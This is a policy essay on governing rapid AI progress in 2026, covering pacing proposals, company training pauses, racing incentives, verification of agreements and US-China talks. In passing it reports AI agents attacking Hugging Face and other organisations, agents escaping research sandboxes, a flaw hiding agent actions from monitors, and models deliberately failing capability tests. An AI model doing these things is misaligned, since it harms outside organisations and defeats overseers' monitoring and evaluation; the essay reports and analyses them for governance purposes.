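Chinese regulators write rules fastest. They published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and had the final version in force by August, partly because they needed no parliamentary vote. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer certain services to the public. But these rules largely concern the content the services produce, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Chinese regulators could therefore miss an acceleration of AI development inside a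 company, much as American regulators could, unless they used other powers.

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025 to summarise evidence on AI once a year. At the recent rate, the time horizon would double three times between reports. The panel can't respond to an emergency, but it could give rival governments a description of the risks that none of them wrote alone, which might help them negotiate.

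### The record of institutions built for speed

In March 2020, as investors rushed to sell assets for cash, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero on a Sunday. Eight days later it promised to support the market for corporate bonds. Companies' borrowing costs soon began to fall, although the Fed bought nothing under that promise until May. The Fed could act quickly because a law from 1932 lets it lend widely in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and because it had designed similar programmes in 2008.

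The Fed's ability to act quickly didn't help when it misread the economy. It left interest rates near zero until March 2022, when annual inflation was already close to 8%. Clayton has named the Fed as a model for governing AI, but an AI agency would have no power comparable to the Fed's ability to create money. The nearest equivalent would be a legal power to stop a training run or an internal deployment for a few days.

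Drug regulators have a different kind of emergency power. A 2004 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a product in an emergency with less evidence than full approval requires. In 2020 it authorised the Covid vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech three weeks after the companies applied, based on a trial of about 44,000 people. Earlier that year it had used the same power for the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on much weaker evidence, and it withdrew the authorisation after 11 weeks because the drug was unlikely to work against Covid. A regulator could not correct a mistake about an open-weight AI model in this way, because nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it.

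Accident investigators find causes but depend on others to act on them. The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a team on call and can demand evidence, but it can only recommend changes. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the US aviation regulator issued a warning within nine days and let the aircraft keep flying. The regulator's analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

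AI has no accident investigation board. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chose the outside investigators and decided what they could see. The closest American precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated major hacks but had no power to demand evidence. An executive order had established it, and in January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. An AI accident board would need its own law to protect its members from being dismissed in the same way.

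All of these bodies also respond to events that are hard to miss, such as a market panic, an outbreak or a crash. AI development might accelerate inside a company without producing such an event until late, so an AI agency would need reports from inside companies before it could use emergency powers well.

### Powers and plans prepared in advance

A legislature can save time by setting the aim in law and letting an agency fill in and update the details. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models above 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). If later models become dangerous with less computing, a threshold fixed in statute will not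 cover them.

In the United States, there are limits to what Congress can achieve by delegating AI regulation to an agency. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to state the agency's powers plainly. An ordinary federal rule also often takes more than a year, because the agency has to publish a draft and consider comments. The agency can skip those steps for "good cause", but a company can challenge that justification in court.

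Lawmakers can act before they are sure if a rule ends unless they renew it. But this works well only if somebody reviews the evidence before they decide whether to renew. Congress set expiry dates for surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then repeatedly renewed several of them until 2020. In September 2025 it made the opposite mistake and let legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks lapse for six weeks during a government shutdown.

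An expiry date can also come too late. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a provision that would block some state AI laws for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In three years, the time horizon would grow about 500-fold at the recent rate and 35-fold at the older one. In November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force, though she hadn't released the full text. Besides setting a fixed date, a law could require a review whenever models pass a stated capability level.

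Emergency plans settle in advance who does what. IFP wants CAISSI to write guidelines covering risk thresholds, the response to each, and ways to move researchers and chips from risky work to safety and defence. IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines exactly, because it thinks the main benefit would come from government and companies rehearsing the "day after" a jump in capability. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND also recommends "break-glass" plans as part of a strategy that keeps several options open while the facts are uncertain. Clark, whose company Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, adds that keeping those options open will be expensive.

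For example, a plan might require a company whose agents attack an outside system to stop the agents, preserve their records and call a named official within 24 hours. That official could order the company to keep similar agents off for up to seven days, and a court or panel would have to approve any extension. CAISSI would examine the model while other agencies warned possible victims. The plan would also have to cover cases where nobody knows whose agents are responsible, as happened at first after the attack on Hugging Face.

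Rehearsals are useful only if somebody fixes the problems they reveal. In 2019 the US government ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. Officials found shortages of protective equipment and confusion over who was in charge. They had fixed little of this when Covid arrived a few months later.

Preparation for one danger can help with another. In 2016, the US standards agency began looking for encryption that quantum computers couldn't break, and it published the first standards in 2024. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, eight large technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to that encryption after AI companies reported new discoveries about cryptography in late 2026. The government judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Replacing encryption everywhere will still take years, but it would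 take much longer if work on the standards had started only in 2026.

### Officials who use AI to keep up

A small agency could use AI to read incident reports, compare companies' safety plans or draft a rule. The British government built a tool called Consult to sort public comments by theme and tested it on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation. The government reported that the tool's results were close to those of human officials. This is a good use because officials can check the tool's sorting by reading a random sample of the comments.

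The risk grows when officials can't check the result or don't try. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report it had written for the Australian government with the help of AI. The report contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An outside academic noticed the errors after the government had published it.

Australia's government acted on a faulty calculation for years. Its "Robodebt" scheme, an automated system with no modern AI, averaged people's yearly incomes to guess whether they had received too much welfare. The government wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Many of them had to prove the calculation wrong, although the burden of proof should have been on the government.

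An AI regulator would have the additional problem that the best tools come from the companies it regulates. Suppose a developer submits a 2,000-page safety case, and an agency with ten reviewers asks that developer's model to find the weak points. The model may miss the same errors as the model that helped write the case. Testing it on documents with known errors would help, but if the agency's staff still can't tell whether the argument holds, they should say so and withhold approval. Otherwise they would be leaving the decision to an AI system that voters can't hold responsible.

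### Which decisions can wait for better advice

Future AI systems may give much better advice than today's, so governments might be wise to postpone some hard questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the extreme version of this idea, that people only have to make AI safe and can then leave everything else to it. Some problems will arise, and some chances to solve problems will disappear, before such advice exists. It also matters when people get access to good advice and whether they use it.

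Detailed rules for sharing the resources of other planets can probably wait, because nobody can exploit those resources yet, but a temporary ban on claiming them may be needed sooner, since whoever claims them first will resist giving them up. Similarly, philosophers and scientists might take decades to decide whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration. But if companies have built large businesses on such systems by then, protecting the systems will be far more expensive than at the start.

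Other decisions have to be made in advance. Hospitals need defences against an AI-designed virus before somebody releases one. Companies need to keep training records from the start because they can't recreate them later. Agreements to share power may also be easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up ahead, because each side has a reason to want protection for the loser.

Waiting for AI advice also assumes that people will be able to tell when to trust it. A government that can't check a model's safety case today may not be able to check a stronger model's advice on how to govern. It can reduce the risk of following bad advice by starting with small questions, where it will soon find out whether the advice was good.

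Large democratic decisions take time, even with excellent advice. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests that at some level of AI capability, the world could hold a constitutional convention to decide how to handle the rest of an intelligence explosion. In its example, 1,000 people would be drawn from all countries in proportion to population, and the first round would last a year. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as it is today, that round would span ten years' worth of progress at today's pace. Governments would have to call the convention well before the explosion or slow AI development while the convention met.

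### The case against acting early

The evidence for an intelligence explosion is still thin, and early rules can be wrong. The EU's AI Act, for example, left out general-purpose models at first, and companies spent money preparing for a 2026 deadline that the EU then moved. If more advanced AI makes better safety standards possible, as Dean Ball expects in Hyperdimensional, a standard written now could block them. Different rules in every state also burden small firms most, because they can't afford a compliance department.

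Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) argues that the White House accord is better than years of agency rulemaking. The accord's first deadlines do come sooner than those of most laws. But a voluntary promise is weakest when a company has the most to gain from breaking it, which is likely to be when its research speeds up.

The strongest historical warning is the American swine flu programme of 1976. After an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine appears to have caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government stopped the programme in December.

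In their 1978 review of the episode for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. The government could have produced it, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. IFP applies a similar idea to AI by favouring measures that would be worth having even if automated research turns out to matter little. A better-funded testing centre, a rehearsed emergency plan, and a law setting out who may order a short stop and when a court must review it all meet that standard. An order to stop a company's research would need much stronger evidence, and governments can wait for it only if they will be able to recognise it and act on it quickly.

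## Can AI development be slowed, and could rivals trust each other to do it?

Companies can slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 for days or weeks, and each decided alone when to resume. A longer slowdown would probably hold only if rivals slowed down too and could check that the others had done so. Today they can spot large data centres from space but cannot reliably tell what the chips inside are doing. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to any limits.

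### Four policies called pacing

Pacing means limiting the speed of some AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The bluntest form is a pause, which stops some kind of work for a time. In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped.

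A speed limit would let companies improve their models by up to a set amount each year. Safety conditions would let a company take the next step once it had shown that its safeguards worked, however long that took. Companies could also do as much work as before but move computing power from automated research to serving customers or making AI safer.

Elon Musk doubts that research will slow, but has suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would make the newest model harder for criminals to misuse, but its developer could still use it to build the next one.

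A speed limit would require a measure of capability that developers can't manipulate, and nobody has one. Suppose regulators let scores on Epoch's index rise by 20 points a year, where the best score has been rising by about 14. Companies now want their models to score high, but near the limit they would want lower scores. A company could train its model to fail some questions, or submit a weaker version and keep the stronger one for its own researchers.

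Auditors could make this harder by keeping the questions secret and testing every version that staff use. They could also train the model further on similar tasks, which often brings out hidden skills. But even without cheating, the scores come late, because a company learns how capable a model is only after training it. The tests are also weakest for the most capable models. METR, for example, has trouble measuring time horizons above 16 hours.

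A government could instead limit computing power, which officials can check before a training run starts. But such a limit would not account for better software. Estimates of yearly gains in software efficiency range from threefold to tenfold, so after two years under a fixed limit, a company could train a model as though it had 9 to 100 times as much computing power.

### An if-then rule

IFP finds the word "pacing" vague and proposes a version that would apply only if a specified danger appeared. The government and companies would first work out which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff away from that research, perhaps to spreading existing AI more widely or to research that makes further automation safer.

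For example, the threshold might be AI agents changing how a model is trained without human review. Suppose a company crosses it while using 50% of its chips for automated research and 30% for customers. It might cut research to 20%, raise the customers' share to 50%, and use the other 10% taken from research to build better monitoring. Once auditors found that the monitoring caught harmful changes, the company could go back to the old division.

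IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today, and doesn't claim that the automation so far justifies using one. People who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely would expect the rule never to apply, which could make agreement easier.

The rule would be hard to enforce, though. An agent that designs experiments uses chips in much the same way as one that answers customers' questions, so a company could pass off its research agents as agents serving customers. A company would also probably cross the threshold just when its research was speeding up and it had the most to lose by stopping.

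### Who wants to slow down, and who objects

Support for slowing down grew firmer during 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together, as Quartz (2026) reported, but it didn't ask anyone to do so yet. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would require. They wanted ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune (2026). IFP points out that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims, including the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D.

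By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," although progress would still seem fast. He worried about AI's growing role in its own development and about the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he proposed that every frontier developer admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where feasible. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow development.

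Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to principles for legislation in November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which leads others to race too. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki backed pacing in more general terms in the September paper he co-wrote with Chan and colleagues.

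Paul Christiano thinks the need is more urgent. He helped invent training models on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre until 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In the Hinton Lectures in November, he argued that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later when it matters most. His third lecture covers transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and what a slowdown would involve. He compares the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but says any such number is a subjective opinion because he has no good model or historical comparison to base it on.

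Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's appeal, saying "whoever wins AI wins." In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Alberto also reports that China's state-run Global Times saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

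Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains if everyone stops where they are, but gives up sales if it delays better models, so self-interest could favor either slowing down or continuing. A company's call for a slowdown is more credible if it accepts limits while it is ahead and lets outsiders decide whether it has met them.

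### The pauses of 2026

The companies' own pauses are the best available evidence of what a slowdown would involve. The table lists OpenAI's main pauses. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts.

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | Some resumed fairly quickly, but many were still paused on 18 August |
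| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking skills | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |

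Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. The August slowdown is therefore an example of a company applying its safety conditions. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

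OpenAI ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If OpenAI had promised its rivals that it would pause, they, like the public, would have gone three weeks without being told that training had resumed.

Even an 11-day pause in training gave OpenAI time to improve its security. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI set teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. An earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could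 have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses from that review that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

The lasting safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. A two-week pause, by comparison, takes up about 4% of a year. If a possible breach of a critical security boundary sets off the highest alarm, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

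Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks. So a government can act within days, but this order restricted who could use the models and didn't require Anthropic to stop its research.

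The companies stopped because they had seen security failures or feared new ones, and nobody has yet tested whether they would stop because progress was too fast. A company that stops alone risks losing ground to rivals that keep going. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic took advantage of the pause, since it must have done most of the work earlier.

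### Why rivals race when both would rather slow down

Two developers can end up racing even if each would prefer that both slow down. In the table, a higher number means a better result for that developer. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

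A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic's policy shows this pressure. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

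The table changes if winning the race is dangerous for the winner too. Suppose a company that races alone has a good chance of losing control of its AI, so that it gets 2 instead of 4. Each company now prefers to slow down as long as the other does. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Many disagreements about pacing come down to whether the winner could use its victory safely. People who think it could expect companies to cheat. If the winner would probably lose control as well, as others believe, the main problem is getting the companies to trust each other.

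Checks can help even with the payoffs in the first table. Suppose A and B have agreed to slow down, B cheats, and A has a probability d of noticing in time to start racing as well. B gets 1 if A notices in time and 4 if not, or 4 − 3d on average. If d is above one third, that is less than the 3 B gets by keeping the agreement. Imperfect checks can therefore deter cheating, but they have to be quick, especially if AI research has sped up.

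### What rivals could check

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Most proposals focus on computing power, because data centres are large and advanced chips come from few factories. IFP describes the main methods, and the table sorts them by how ready they are.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and heat sensors | Where large data centres are and roughly how active they are | Usable now |
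| Records of chip production and sales | How many chips a country or company should have | Usable, but smuggling leaves gaps |
| Inspections on site | Which machines and records are there | Possible now, but intrusive |
| Meters on a data centre's power supply | What type of work the chips are doing | In development |
| Secure features built into chips | Facts about a computation without its contents | In development, with some basic features on sale |
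| Repeating a sample of the work | Whether the chips did what their owner declared | In development |
| An AI inspector that reads secrets and then wipes its memory | Whether the owner broke the agreement | In development, and both sides would have to trust it |

According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on such technology by some optimistic counts, and most of the promising ideas are not yet working prototypes. Without the technology, governments would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. IFP warns that pacing could then become "a euphemism for pausing."

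The newer methods could help inspectors catch cheating on declared chips by checking a random sample of the work. Suppose a company secretly uses 5% of its declared chips for a forbidden training run and reports the work as customer service. If inspectors repeat 100 randomly chosen pieces of work, they have about a 99% chance of picking at least one from the secret run (1 − 0.95^100). But sampling would not reveal chips the company never declared. If a country has a million advanced chips and the estimate of that number is off by 10%, the country could be hiding 100,000, about as many as xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024.

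IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centres. It also proposes a contest in which teams would get small clusters of chips and sign mock agreements. They would win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. A testbed for such work might cost tens of millions of dollars.

Software is much harder to check than hardware. A large data centre needs as much electricity as a city, but a better training method may fit on a few pages, and an employee can memorise it and take it to another company. A trained model fits on a few disks. Even a meter that works well may not distinguish training from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which looks much like serving customers.

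Arms control offers encouraging and discouraging precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit missiles in 1972 because each could count the other's silos by satellite. Under a 1987 treaty, each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. But the 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme in laboratories that looked like ordinary ones. Rivals could monitor large data centres much as they did silos, but research into better software would be harder to detect.

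### Using export controls to gain time

The United States could also slow down without an agreement if it were far enough ahead. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and that its best models are about eight months ahead. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their current pace, that lead would last 16 months, and a two-year lead would last four years.

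IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on American models' answers could add about seven more months, though that figure comes from the American industry, which wants such protection. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years. But a thief who copied an American model could erase much of that lead overnight, and IFP says AI companies can't yet stop a capable state from stealing one.

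Current controls have large gaps. The United States allows some powerful chips to go to China, smugglers supply others, and Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The White House claims that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, was trained on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. On 16 November 2026, the Trump administration announced a rule requiring licences to ship such chips to Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China threatened countermeasures.

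A longer lead makes AI development safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down, and no law requires it to. The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. China has less reason to accept limits that preserve an American advantage, and the more chips it makes for itself, the less others can learn from American sales records about what chips it has.

### What the US–China dialogue has achieved

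American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

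It is unclear whether that meeting took place. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI, but the news reports don't mention a separate session of the dialogue. In its official summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

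The clearest result was on weapons, where Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader agreement on AI safety, but the other reports don't confirm it. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

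A warning channel could be useful even if neither country limits anything. OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If such agents had broken into a Chinese power company, China might have suspected the American government, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. IFP suggests that the two countries also use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for automated research and to discuss which verification tools each would accept. Agreement on guidelines has a precedent, since companies from both countries signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

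### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

States that can't agree might threaten each other instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before the rival could use AI to dominate it. It might start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Each side would avoid a reckless sprint because it expected the other to sabotage it. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

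In the payoff table, such a threat lowers what a company or country can expect from racing alone, much as a good chance of detection does. It could also support an agreement, since both sides would know what might happen if the agreement collapsed.

But deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas accelerating AI research may look from outside like ordinary work in a data centre. A government that feared it would notice too late might attack early, or attack because of a false report. Copies of the model stored elsewhere could survive the attack, and a strike on another nuclear power's territory could start a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

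Sabotage can also drive a programme into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret nuclear weapons programme. In a 2011 study, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer attributed that programme to the attack. Better monitoring would make a mistaken attack less likely, but it would also show each side what to target.

### Lost benefits, a later surge and careless rivals

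A slowdown could lead to more deaths by delaying medical advances. Amodei accepts this, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save as many lives on average. Nobody has measured either effect, and the delay might not lower the risk at all.

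How much a slowdown would delay cures also depends on what is slowed. Clinical trials take years, whichever model designed the drug. IFP's version would give medical researchers more computing power and let them keep using existing models, so it should delay cures much less than a general pause.

Another objection is that progress would surge when a pause ended, because companies would have kept buying chips. At the usual rate of growth in chips, they would have 3.3 times as much computing after a year. If they stopped all training and software research for that year and then used all of this computing at once, the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues found implies a jump of about 8 points on Epoch's index, or almost seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The pause would have gained only about five months, and society would have to absorb the jump all at once.

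A company can reduce the surge by restarting in stages, as OpenAI did in August when it carried out smaller training runs and tests before its largest run. A speed limit that continued after the pause would have a similar effect. The pause could still be worthwhile if safety researchers used the time well, but they would have to work with existing models.

Finally, a slowdown might put less careful developers in front. A law binding every American developer would deal with part of this problem, and IFP thinks the government might be able to enforce one today without new technology. But the law would not cover Chinese developers. If they kept their present pace, a 25-day pause (the combined length of OpenAI's two training pauses) would use up about a tenth of an eight-month American lead. A year-long pause would leave American developers four months behind.
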